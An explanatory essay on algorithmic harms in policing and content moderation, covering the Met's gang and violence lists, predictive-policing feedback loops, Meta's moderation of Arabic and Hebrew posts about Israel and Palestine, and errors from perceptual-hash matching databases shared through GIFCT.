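The Gangs Matrix's replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people for violent offences whether or not police think they belong to a gang. Ffrench and Whitfield, two critics of the Matrix, acknowledge that the new system is more systematic, limits how long an offence counts, and does not share names with partner agencies. These changes address much of the harm caused by treating friendships and videos as signs of violence and by sharing names with landlords. Ffrench and Whitfield still call the new system discriminatory, because two-thirds of the people on it are Black and the Met hasn't explained why.

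| List | People | Black | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs Matrix, October 2017 | 3,783 | 78% | 14% |
| Gangs Matrix, October 2021 | 2,012 | 80% | 8% |
| Violence Harm Assessment, March 2024 | 1,413 | 67% | 29% |

People also leave the new list faster. The Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026) show 1,632 people on it on 3 July 2026. In the previous four months, 770 people had joined and 710 had left, so about 45% of those on the list in March were gone by July. The average stay on the Matrix was more than two years.

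### How patrols can produce their own evidence

An offence-based list still depends on which offences the police discover. If officers search people on a list more often, they will find more of the knives those people carry, and each knife adds to the person's score. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's flags produce the data that justify its next flags. Amnesty argued that the Matrix increased stop and search. Arditti and Bryant replied that Amnesty had offered no evidence, and the mayor's office found only that people had less contact with the police after leaving the list. This could be because being listed had caused the contact, or because officers removed people who had already calmed down.

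The loop is easier to analyse in predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled it in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) with an urn of coloured balls. In the model, two districts, North and South, have equal crime rates. The urn contains *N* balls for North and *S* for South, representing the crimes police have recorded in each. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol its district and put the ball back. A patrol is equally likely to record a crime in either district, and if it does, the police add another ball for that district.

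Because the probability of finding a crime is equal, the next recorded crime will be in North with probability *N*/(*N* + *S*). North's expected share of the balls after that crime is

[*N*/(*N* + *S*)] × [(*N* + 1)/(*N* + *S* + 1)] + [*S*/(*N* + *S*)] × [*N*/(*N* + *S* + 1)] = *N*/(*N* + *S*)

which is the share it had before. So nothing pulls the patrols back towards an even split. If past over-policing has left North with 20 recorded crimes and South with 10, North can expect two-thirds of the patrols indefinitely, although the districts are equally safe.

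Chance alone can also make the two districts' records diverge. Suppose each district starts with one ball and the first recorded crime is in North. North now has a two-thirds chance of getting the next patrol, and if that patrol also records a crime, the chance rises to three-quarters. After *n* recorded crimes, any particular sequence with *k* in North has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/[*k*!(*n* − *k*)!] such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1) for every value of *k*, so a record with every crime in North is as likely as an even split. After 100 crimes, there is about a 50% chance that one district is getting more than three-quarters of the patrols.

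If North really does have slightly more crime, the result is worse. North eventually gets nearly all the patrols, even if it has only 52% of the crime, though this takes a very long time when the difference is so small.

Ensign and colleagues also found a remedy for the model. When a patrol records a crime, the police add a ball with probability *S*/(*N* + *S*) if the crime was in North and *N*/(*N* + *S*) if it was in South. Crimes from the more heavily patrolled district then count for less, and the shares settle in proportion to the true crime rates. Reports from residents also weaken the loop, since people report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby. But residents report some crimes more than others, and the remedy assumes that police know how their patrols affected what they recorded.

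### Oakland and Los Angeles

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the idea on real police records in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product that forecasts where crimes will happen, on records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. Drug use appeared to be spread across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas.

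The algorithm would have sent police back to those areas. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. When Lum and Isaac simulated extra patrols leading to 20% more recorded crimes in the targeted places, the algorithm predicted crime there with increasing confidence.

This was a simulation, and Oakland's police did not patrol according to it. Drug offences are also close to the worst case, because police usually find out about them by looking for them. PredPol's makers said they did not use their software to predict drug crime.

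In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler analysed a trial on actual patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map of places to patrol, and chance decided whether the algorithm or the department's crime analysts made it. The share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol, but random assignment makes this a stronger test of the software's immediate effect than a simulation would be.

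However, the trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, and both relied on past police records. If the analysts' maps were already biased, an equally biased algorithm would have produced the same result. The trial also could not detect a slow feedback loop, because the two methods took turns in the same divisions and each day's arrests became part of the history available to both. Finally, it covered burglary and car crime, which victims usually report. The trial is therefore good evidence that replacing analysts with this software did not quickly make arrests more unequal, but it does little to resolve the concern about Oakland's drug arrests.

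### Predictive policing in Britain

Kent Police began using PredPol in 2013 and dropped it in 2018 after struggling to show that it had reduced crime. Other forces built their own tools. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 32 British forces had used systems that predict where crime will happen, and 11 had used systems that predict who will commit it. Amnesty called for a ban on both kinds of system, arguing that they repeat the bias in records of stops and arrests.

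The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces have limited resources and that the public expects them to patrol where people report the most crime. Trials of hotspot policing partly support this, since extra patrols in small, high-crime areas have generally reduced crime there without simply moving it nearby. But those trials don't show that a force has identified the right areas or can predict an individual's behaviour.

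The government has decided to expand these methods. In August 2025 it announced an initial £4 million for a crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030, that would use AI to forecast where crime is likely. In January 2026 it promised more than £115 million over three years for AI in policing, including a national centre called Police.AI. The Ministry of Justice had also been studying whether data on offenders could help predict who would commit murder, and described the project as research only.

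Ministers say the map will help police stop knife crime before it happens. They plan to combine records from police, councils and social services, including the locations of past incidents and the behaviour of known offenders. Hospital and witness reports of stabbings depend little on where officers patrol, but records about known offenders depend on police attention because officers have more to write down about people they watch closely.

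## Meta's moderation of Arabic posts about Israel and Palestine

Meta removes posts from Facebook and Instagram that incite violence or support terrorism. Like predictive policing software, which learns from what officers have recorded, Meta's software learns from its reviewers' past decisions, including their mistakes. During the fighting of May 2021, and again after October 2023, Palestinians complained that Meta was deleting news, mourning and criticism of Israel, while others complained that it left incitement online in both Hebrew and Arabic. There is good evidence for both complaints.

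### The list, the classifiers and the reviewers

Meta bars organisations and people it lists as "dangerous" from its platforms and forbids other users to support them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), Meta relies heavily on the US government's terrorist lists to compile its own. The American lists include Hamas, which governed Gaza, and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, both political movements with armed wings. American law makes it a crime to give "material support" to a group on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations. Human Rights Watch argues that, as far as the public knows, this law doesn't stop a listed group from using a free platform, so Meta has gone further than the law requires.

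In 2023 Meta also banned praise, which included speaking positively about a listed group or giving it "a sense of achievement". People could report on Hamas, discuss it neutrally or condemn it, but if their intention was unclear, Meta removed the post by default. Meta made no general exception for praise of a group's work in government. A resident who thanked a Hamas-run council online for repairing a water main would have broken the rule. Meta's definition of praise was overbroad because it made removing such a post correct.

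Users post far too much for people to check, so Meta relies on classifiers, programs that sort posts into types. Its "hostile speech" classifiers score posts by how likely they are to break the rules, and Meta can remove a post that scores above a threshold before anyone has looked at it. Meta also uses matching databases to remove copies of banned images and videos. Human reviewers, many employed by contractors, handle some of the other cases, and Meta uses their decisions to train later classifiers. A user who breaks a rule usually gets a "strike". Someone who breaks the rule on dangerous organisations could lose the use of live video for 30 days.

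### May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, in East Jerusalem, grew into a war between Israel and Hamas. Meta's Oversight Board later called for an independent study of whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. Meta commissioned BSR, a corporate social responsibility consultancy, which published its review in September 2022. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions, studied internal data, and examined individual removals and account restrictions.

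BSR found that Meta mistakenly removed more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones, relative to the number of speakers, and that Meta's software flagged possible violations in Arabic at a significantly higher rate. BSR left Meta's figures out of its report because it judged them not good enough for formal publication, so readers can't tell how large these differences were. It also could not calculate a false-alarm rate for either language, because nobody knew how many posts from the region broke the rules.

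BSR attributed much of the difference in detection between Arabic and Hebrew posts to how Meta had set up its system. Meta's list of dangerous organisations mostly affected Arabic speakers, and it had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew. Arabic posts may also have broken the rules more often, for instance by praising Hamas, and BSR had no data to rule this out.

The Arabic classifier was also probably less accurate on the Palestinian dialect. Spoken Arabic varies widely between countries, and Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Their misreadings then went into the training data. Cases rose as much as tenfold on the worst days, and Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers to keep up.

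The best-known mistake was made by a person and involved no machine learning. On 7 May, Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites, during prayers. People posted about the mosque with the hashtag #AlAqsa, but Meta was hiding the hashtag from search results. A contractor's employee had mistakenly added it to a blocklist after taking terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta explained the mistake on 12 May, the day after it learned of the block.

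BSR found "unintentional bias", meaning that rules and practices that looked neutral did more harm to Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. It found no sign that Meta or its staff had meant to favour either side. The finding of bias is fairly strong evidence that the harm occurred, because Meta paid for the review and had reason to prefer a different answer. The review is weaker evidence about intent, because BSR relied on what Meta's staff told it and the data they shared.

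In its reply, Meta (2022) agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, and said it was studying another six. It had already launched a Hebrew classifier and required its own staff to approve additions to the blocklist. The only recommendation it rejected was to fund public research into what counterterrorism law requires of platforms, saying it relies on its lawyers and the sanctions authorities. It also said its reply was not an admission that BSR was right.

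### The incitement that Meta missed

BSR found that Meta had missed more violations in Hebrew than in Arabic. Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. As well as wrongly deleting more of Palestinians' own posts, Meta therefore left up more of the threats against them. Its classifiers could not detect some of the worst incitement because it was on WhatsApp, which is encrypted. People told BSR that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp to organise attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis and on journalists.

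Meta also missed incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, some of it from Palestinian political authorities. Jewish organisations recorded clearly antisemitic posts that stayed up, though BSR could not verify their data. Enforcing the rules less strictly in Arabic would have left more of this material online. It is hard to say how much there was in either language because Meta may never learn about posts it missed, although it may hear from authors whose posts it wrongly removed.

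### Lower thresholds after October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed an estimated 1,200 people. The attackers took about 240 hostages, and some attackers broadcast their actions on social media. Instagram reported a five- to tenfold increase in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*.

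Meta normally required 80% certainty before its software removed a hostile comment on Instagram. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research centre, says that Meta cut this threshold to 40% for Israel, the Palestinian territories and several neighbouring countries, then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. Meta later told its Oversight Board that it had lowered several thresholds for posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages.

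Suppose the classifier's scores are accurate, so that a quarter of the comments scoring 25% break the rules. A thousand comments scoring between 25% and 40% might average 32%. Removing them would catch 320 violations and delete 680 harmless comments. If the classifier overestimates the danger in Palestinian dialect, as BSR's findings suggest it might, even more of the deleted comments would be harmless. Meta might have been right to accept these mistaken removals for a few days, depending on how much harm it expected a missed threat to do. But by 11 December it had still not restored the thresholds that the Board asked about.

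That month the Oversight Board ruled on two automatic removals from early in the war. The first, *Al-Shifa Hospital*, concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, some of them children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. The caption blamed the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army. A classifier removed the video as too graphic, and Meta's software rejected the user's appeal because the classifier's confidence score was so high, all without anyone at Meta looking at the video. The Board thought the lower thresholds might have contributed to the removal.

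After the Board chose the case, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen. Meta could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules prohibited, but said the post should have stayed up either way because it was raising awareness. The wording of the rule was partly at fault, because it made no exception for such posts even though Meta's stated reasons for the rule allowed for them. The classifier was also partly at fault, because it seemed unable to take account of a caption that condemned the violence.

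The other post, described in the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, was sympathetic to Israelis. A Facebook user shared footage of a woman begging for her life as kidnappers drove her away, and urged people to watch it to understand the horror of the attack. Meta removed the post, which was correct under its rules because they banned footage of the moment of a terrorist attack, even from people who condemned it. The Board thought the ban was justified at first because it protected the hostages' dignity and made it harder to use the videos as propaganda.

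Families then began sharing such videos to draw attention to the hostages, and the overbroad rule restricted the speech of people who supported the victims it was meant to protect. Around 20 October, Meta made an exception for accounts in a programme that guarantees extra human review. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November but did not announce this until 5 December. The Board said that Meta should have acted sooner.

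The Board accepted that emergencies can justify temporary restrictions, and approved of Meta withholding strikes for some automatic removals. It did not accept that safety justified removing footage of possible war crimes in doubtful cases. Meta accepted both decisions but planned no concrete policy changes to its automated moderation, according to The Daily Beast's *Meta Oversight Board Reverses Decision to Take Down 2 Israel-Hamas Videos*.

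### Human Rights Watch's thousand cases

In October 2023, Human Rights Watch asked social media users in English, Arabic and Hebrew for evidence of censorship on any side of the conflict. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports by email, and it excluded those that lacked evidence or involved possible incitement. After adding a few public cases, it had 1,050 that it judged wrongful. In 1,049 of them, Meta had restricted peaceful support for Palestinians, and in the other it had removed support for Israel.

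That ratio doesn't measure how often Meta censored each side. People chose whether to write in, and those who follow a human rights group and trust it with a complaint may differ from other users. Nobody knows how many similar posts Meta left up, and Human Rights Watch acknowledges that Meta allowed much pro-Palestinian speech. Most of the posts were also in English, so they provide little evidence about the Arabic classifier.

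The collection is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes Meta made. Human Rights Watch found hundreds of cases in which a neutral mention of Hamas led to a removal. Instagram took down a Turkish broadcaster's report that quoted Gaza's health ministry, presumably because the ministry belonged to the Hamas government. Meta most often cited "spam" as the reason for a removal, even for comments such as "Ceasefire Now". More than 300 people showed that they had been unable to appeal. Some users said they had begun to post less about the war, which is a chilling effect.

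### Requests from the Israeli government

Meta has said it never intends to suppress a community or a point of view. The digital rights group Access Now disputes this in *It's not a glitch*, citing removals it has recorded. A pattern of wrongful removals is good evidence of neglect but can't establish intent. A government that reports posts to Meta may have its own aims, whatever Meta intends.

Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, asks platforms to remove posts that it thinks break the platforms' rules. It doesn't need a court order, because the platform is free to refuse. Human Rights Watch cites press reports that Israeli prosecutors made 9,500 such requests in the first weeks of the war, nearly 60% of them to Meta, and that platforms complied with 94%. The high rate could mean that the requests were accurate or that the platforms deferred to a government. Meta applies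 removals under its own rules worldwide, whereas a removal based on Israeli law should apply only in Israel.

Israel made similar requests during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Israel asked Meta to remove posts mourning Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, posts supporting Iran's attacks, and images of missile impacts. Meta complied in some cases. It lists Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a dangerous organisation, so praise for the Guard's missile launches can break its rules, but it has no equivalent rule against praise for Israeli or American strikes. Meta replied that anyone can report a post and that it applies the same policies whoever reports it. This may well be true, but a government can use a one-sided policy against its critics even when Meta applies it correctly.

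### How software misreads dialect and quotation

Research on American English had already identified the problem with dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, examined tweets that people had labelled to train classifiers. Tweets in African American English were more likely to carry labels such as "offensive", and classifiers trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label them offensive as other tweets. Annotators labelled fewer of the African American English tweets as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. Much of the bias had therefore come from annotators judging an unfamiliar way of speaking.

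Language models have learned from far more text, but they can still be biased against speakers of a particular dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave several models, including GPT-4, statements in African American English or standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more often convicted them in hypothetical trials. The study did not test content moderation or cover Arabic.

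Classifiers can also confuse mentioning a statement with endorsing it. Someone who condemns a slogan usually has to repeat it, so her post contains the same words as a supporter's. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić et al., 2024) found that recent language models still made this mistake and flagged posts that quoted hateful or false claims to rebut them. Explaining the distinction in the models' instructions reduced the errors.

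Suppose a woman in Nablus writes this in Arabic:

"My nephew, *yu'burni*, came home chanting 'Glory to the Qassam Brigades', and I told him those men have brought us nothing but funerals."

*Yu'burni*, literally "may he bury me", is an endearment in Levantine Arabic, the group of dialects that includes Palestinian. It expresses the speaker's hope that she will die before someone she loves. An annotator who doesn't know the phrase may take it for talk of killing, and a classifier trained on such labels will associate it with threats. The training data also includes many posts in which people sincerely used a slogan associated with the Qassam Brigades, Hamas's armed wing.

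Many simple classifiers in effect start with the odds that an ordinary post breaks the rules and multiply them for each suspicious feature. For example, the odds might start at 1 to 19, a 5% chance, with the endearment tripling them and the slogan multiplying them by six.

| What the classifier counts as suspicious | Odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The endearment only | 3 to 19 | 14% |
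| The slogan only | 6 to 19 | 24% |
| Both | 18 to 19 | 49% |

The post stays up at the normal threshold of 80%. At 40% or 25%, Meta removes it even though it criticises Hamas, but neither mistake alone would have been enough for removal. Better labels from people who know the dialect would lower the score to 24%. To lower it further, the software would have to recognise that the woman is quoting the chant to reject it.

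7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, complains that after 7 October Meta blocked the Arabic hashtag for "Al-Aqsa Flood", Hamas's name for its attack, but not the Hebrew one for "Swords of Iron", Israel's name for its war. Blocking the Arabic hashtag affects journalists and critics of Hamas, who would also use it, as much as Hamas's supporters, though Meta could reply that it had designated only the attack as terrorism.

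Someone who endorses a slogan may not mean what others hear in it. Some people hear "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free" as a call to destroy Israel, and others as a call for equal rights. In September 2024, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up three posts that used the phrase, because the words alone did not break Meta's rules.

### Changes since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta said it would narrow its automatic scanning to focus on serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the old approach had caused "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta now relies more on user reports for less serious violations. The change probably helped Palestinians less than it helped most users, because posts that mention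 Hamas fall under the terrorism rules, which Meta still enforces automatically.

By August 2025 Meta had reduced its enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Some of that drop would come from removing fewer posts, even if the software had not improved. Critics say Meta's 2025 policy changes have increased antisemitic content, but Meta denies this, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

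Meta has also begun to publish its precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, puts wrongful removals that quarter at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. At the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

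These are global averages, which can hide a serious problem in one dialect. If one removal in 200 involved a post in Palestinian Arabic and half of those removals were wrong, raising their precision to 91% would improve the global figure by only 0.2 percentage points. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff check a sample of removed posts against the company's own rules. Removing a post that thanked a Hamas-run council would therefore count as correct if the rules prohibited it. The measure also excludes incitement that Meta missed.

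7amleh has continued to collect complaints. *Power & Pushback* (Arria, 2026), an article for the pro-Palestinian site Mondoweiss, describes the group's study of 3,520 cases from 2021 to 2025. Meta acted most often under its rule on dangerous organisations, and in almost 70% of cases it had not clearly told users which rule they had broken. Complaints collected by a campaign group can't show how common such cases are, but users who don't know what they did wrong will struggle to appeal.

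Meta is replacing many of its older classifiers and reviewers with language models. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and are better at understanding slang and cultural context. Meta says it uses them only where they have consistently outperformed its existing methods. They could well interpret Palestinian Arabic better than a reviewer who doesn't speak it. But Meta isn't changing its rules with this change in systems, so a more capable model will enforce an overbroad rule more thoroughly.

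*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026, and that the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff. Meta says people still make the final decision when someone appeals against the loss of an account, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that users could often appeal only to more AI. If the same model decides both the removal and the appeal, it will probably repeat its mistake, as Meta's classifier did with the Al-Shifa video.

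## Matching databases: a Colombian cartoon and Syrian war footage

A matching database applies one past decision to every copy of an image, whereas a classifier assesses each post separately and may remove one copy but leave another. Matching is therefore very effective against terrorist videos that a platform has already identified, but a single wrong entry can remove a lawful image everywhere. This happened on Facebook in 2022 to a cartoon about police violence in Colombia.

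### How fingerprints match

Each fingerprint in a matching database is a hash, a short string of bits that software computes from the picture. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so anyone could avoid a match by resaving the image at lower quality. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly.

To compute a very simple perceptual hash, the software shrinks a picture to a grid of 16 grey squares and finds their median brightness. It writes a 1 for each square brighter than the median and a 0 for each darker one. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions where their bits differ, called the Hamming distance. It reports a match if the distance is within a set limit, here two.

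| Picture | Fingerprint | Distance | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned image | 1100 1010 0011 0101 | 0 | Yes |
| Copy with a small logo added | 1100 1010 0011 0110 | 2 | Yes |
| Cropped copy | 0110 1100 1001 0101 | 6 | No |
| Unrelated picture | 0101 0110 1010 1100 | 8 | No |
| Exact copy, posted to condemn it | 1100 1010 0011 0101 | 0 | Yes |

Raising the limit to six would catch the cropped copy, but 3,985 of the 12,870 possible fingerprints with eight ones and eight zeros are within six bits of the banned image's. If all 12,870 were equally common, nearly a third of all pictures would match by accident, compared with about one in 200 at a limit of two.

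Longer fingerprints mostly solve this problem. PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, uses 256 bits, and platforms commonly count two pictures as a match if their fingerprints differ in 31 bits or fewer. If each bit were random and independent, the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 bits, and the chance of an accidental match would be below one in a trillion trillion trillion. Real pictures are less random than that, so the true chance is higher. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), which tested PDQ and other methods on a million images, notes that there has been little public evaluation of such methods.

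Accidental matches are still rare enough that matching largely avoids the base-rate problem, in which most of a classifier's flags are wrong because the threats it looks for are rare. Bugs can do more damage than accidental matches. Meta had to restore more than 413,000 posts in early 2022 because of a bug in its matching software, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group in Washington.

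Even perfect matching can't show why someone posted a picture. The Center for Democracy & Technology argues that this matters little for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere whatever the context. But it matters a great deal for a photograph of bodies after an attack, which a terrorist may post to boast and a reporter to inform. If someone wrongly adds an image to the database, the software will also wrongly flag every copy it finds.

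### The police cartoon

In September 2020, during widespread protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the national police crest, showing three officers kicking and beating someone on the ground, with the motto "Bolillo y Pata", or "Baton and Kick".

According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a matching database that Meta kept for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image was added to such a database, so either two reviewers misread the cartoon or it was added without the required agreement.

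Meta's software removed the comment in January 2022, 16 months after the user posted it. Meta can set these databases to scan old posts as well as new ones, which probably explains how a comment with three views and no complaints could disappear so late. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal for a different reason, its rule against incitement to violence. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

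The software had also removed the same cartoon when other people posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 210 (98%) won. Because all these removals involved one picture, the appeals were much better evidence of a bad database entry than appeal rates usually are. But the entry stayed in the database, so the software could keep removing the cartoon.

The removals and successful appeals triggered Meta's warning system, which alerted an engineering team at about the time the user's comment came down. Meta still hadn't reviewed the entry a month later, when the Board asked about the case. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing it. Apparently, nobody had to act on the alert by a particular date.

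Once the Board took the case, Meta restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties it had imposed on users. Meta told the Board how many posts it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, saying the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

The removal was a classification error, because the cartoon broke none of Meta's rules. The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked whether Colombian officials played any part in the removal, since those officials had asked platforms to take down other material linked to dissidents. Meta attributed the cartoon's entry in the database to a reviewer's mistake.

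### What Meta changed

The Board asked Meta to re-examine entries that led to many successful appeals, set a time limit for removing wrong entries, and publish how often each kind of database contained them.

In its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta said it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses a database entry so that someone can review it after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of all the appeals. Reviewers can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" database, which protects later copies from removal. For some established databases, Meta already identified entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

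Meta has since added software that detects when an entry is matching a growing number of harmless posts. Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) says that the software covers all its databases for dangerous organisations, the category that included the cartoon. Meta should now notice a similar mistake sooner, though its staff still have to review the entry.

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a progress list updated in June 2026, marks the first recommendation as complete, although Meta agreed to only part of it, and the second, the time limit, as still in progress. Meta refused the third, arguing that error rates for a single database would mislead people because a later stage of moderation may correct an earlier mistake. That is a good reason to publish an explanation with the figures, but without any figures outsiders can't tell whether the circuit breaker works.

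### The Syrian footage

A circuit breaker also depends on people appealing, and many of those who filmed the war in Syria could not. In 2017 YouTube introduced a machine-learning classifier to find extremist videos. Unlike a matching database, it could flag footage that no reviewer had seen. That August, Syrian media groups and foreign journalists found that YouTube had removed videos of air strikes and their victims, and in some cases whole channels.

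The Syrian Archive, a Berlin group that collects and verifies footage of the war, had saved copies of nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos by June 2020. Of these, 21%, or more than 360,000, were no longer available on YouTube. Human Rights Watch did a similar check of its own reports in April 2020. Since 2007 it had cited 5,396 items on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube as evidence of abuses, and 619 of them, or 11%, had disappeared.

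These counts don't measure how many mistakes the 2017 classifier made, because Human Rights Watch's figure covers three companies and many countries, and people in a war zone may have good reasons to delete their own videos. The counts still show that investigators can't rely on platforms to preserve evidence.

YouTube restored some of the channels after complaints, and acknowledged that with so many videos it sometimes made the wrong decision. But someone had to complain first, and a cameraman could not do so if he had been killed or imprisoned, or had lost access to his account while fleeing. The Syrian Archive's copies survived, but its staff could copy only the videos they had found in time.

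Much of this footage looks like propaganda. Someone filming a bombed street may record the same bodies, rifles and flags that appear in a recruitment video, and armed groups' media offices also filmed real attacks on civilians. Viewers can't tell the uploader's purpose from a title that gives only a place and a date. YouTube allowed documentary footage but expected uploaders to provide context, which is hard during a bombardment. Some of the removals were classification errors, but others may have resulted from this requirement, which newsrooms could meet more easily than witnesses.

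A propaganda video that a fighter shares to frighten his enemies may also be evidence that a prosecutor needs to identify him. In August 2017, the same month that Syrian channels were disappearing, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of murdering 33 people. The warrant relied heavily on videos of killings that had circulated on social media.

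If a platform adds an execution video to a matching database, its software will detect the video as easily when a human rights lawyer posts it as when the killer does. The Center for Democracy & Technology therefore proposed that Meta remove matches automatically only when the material would break its rules in any context, and send the rest to human reviewers.

Users can also supply some of the missing context. When Meta removes a post as hate speech, it now lets the user explain the post's purpose in an appeal. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), more than seven million people appealed hate speech removals in February 2024. Eight in ten explained their purpose, and one in five of those said they had wanted to raise awareness. Some may have been lying, but a reviewer can at least check the stated purpose against the post.

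### The industry's shared database

The case for automatic matching is strongest in the hours after an attack, when copies of a video can spread too fast for human reviewers to remove. In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Over the next 24 hours Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video, 1.2 million of which it blocked during upload.

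The speed matters because these videos can inspire further attacks. The man who murdered ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022 had modeled himself on the Christchurch gunman. Twitch cut off his livestream within two minutes, but a copy on another site, Streamable, got more than three million views.

Because copies move between sites, companies share fingerprints through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. It had 33 members at the end of 2024, including Streamable, which joined that year (GIFCT, 2025). About two dozen services were using its database or connecting to it. Seven more companies joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

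GIFCT also has an emergency procedure for attacks with an online element. It used this seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, but the figures may not be comparable because it revised the procedure during 2025. GIFCT's *News & Updates* lists six emergencies between 14 September and 21 October 2026 over content made by attackers, in places as far apart as Zagreb and Kuching, Malaysia.

The shared database originally covered only images and videos from groups on the UN's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) now allows material that is linked to a terrorist group on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, was made by an attacker or accomplice in an attack that triggered the emergency procedure, or fits a category of terrorist behaviour. The last of these includes attackers' manifestos and publications that carry a terrorist group's branding.

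When GIFCT widened the rules in 2021, rights groups worried about overbroad censorship. GIFCT's director, Nicholas Rasmussen, accepted that doing too much could violate people's freedom of expression (Culliford, 2021).

At the end of 2024 the database held fingerprints of about 408,000 distinct items, nearly all images and videos. About 91% of the fingerprints had a label for a type of behaviour. "Glorification of terrorist acts" accounted for 76% of these labels and imminent, credible threats for 2%, so most of the database depends on a judgement about what a video is for. Glorification is one of the terms that the UN Human Rights Committee wants states to define clearly. The high share doesn't show that the entries are wrong, since a film celebrating a massacre belongs in that category.

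### How one company's mistake reaches others

GIFCT's *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (2026) says that members act on matches under their own policies, so adding a fingerprint to the shared database doesn't automatically remove anything. A company can look at a post before deciding whether to remove it, but a small company may not have anyone who can judge it.

Suppose a large platform adds a clip of a bombed Syrian hospital to a shared database and labels it as glorification because a militant group's logo appears in the corner. A small file-sharing site with no Arabic speakers on staff finds a match and deletes the clip. The uploader appeals to the site and wins, but the entry stays in the database. Other companies may keep deleting the clip, and the platform that made the mistake may never hear about the appeal.

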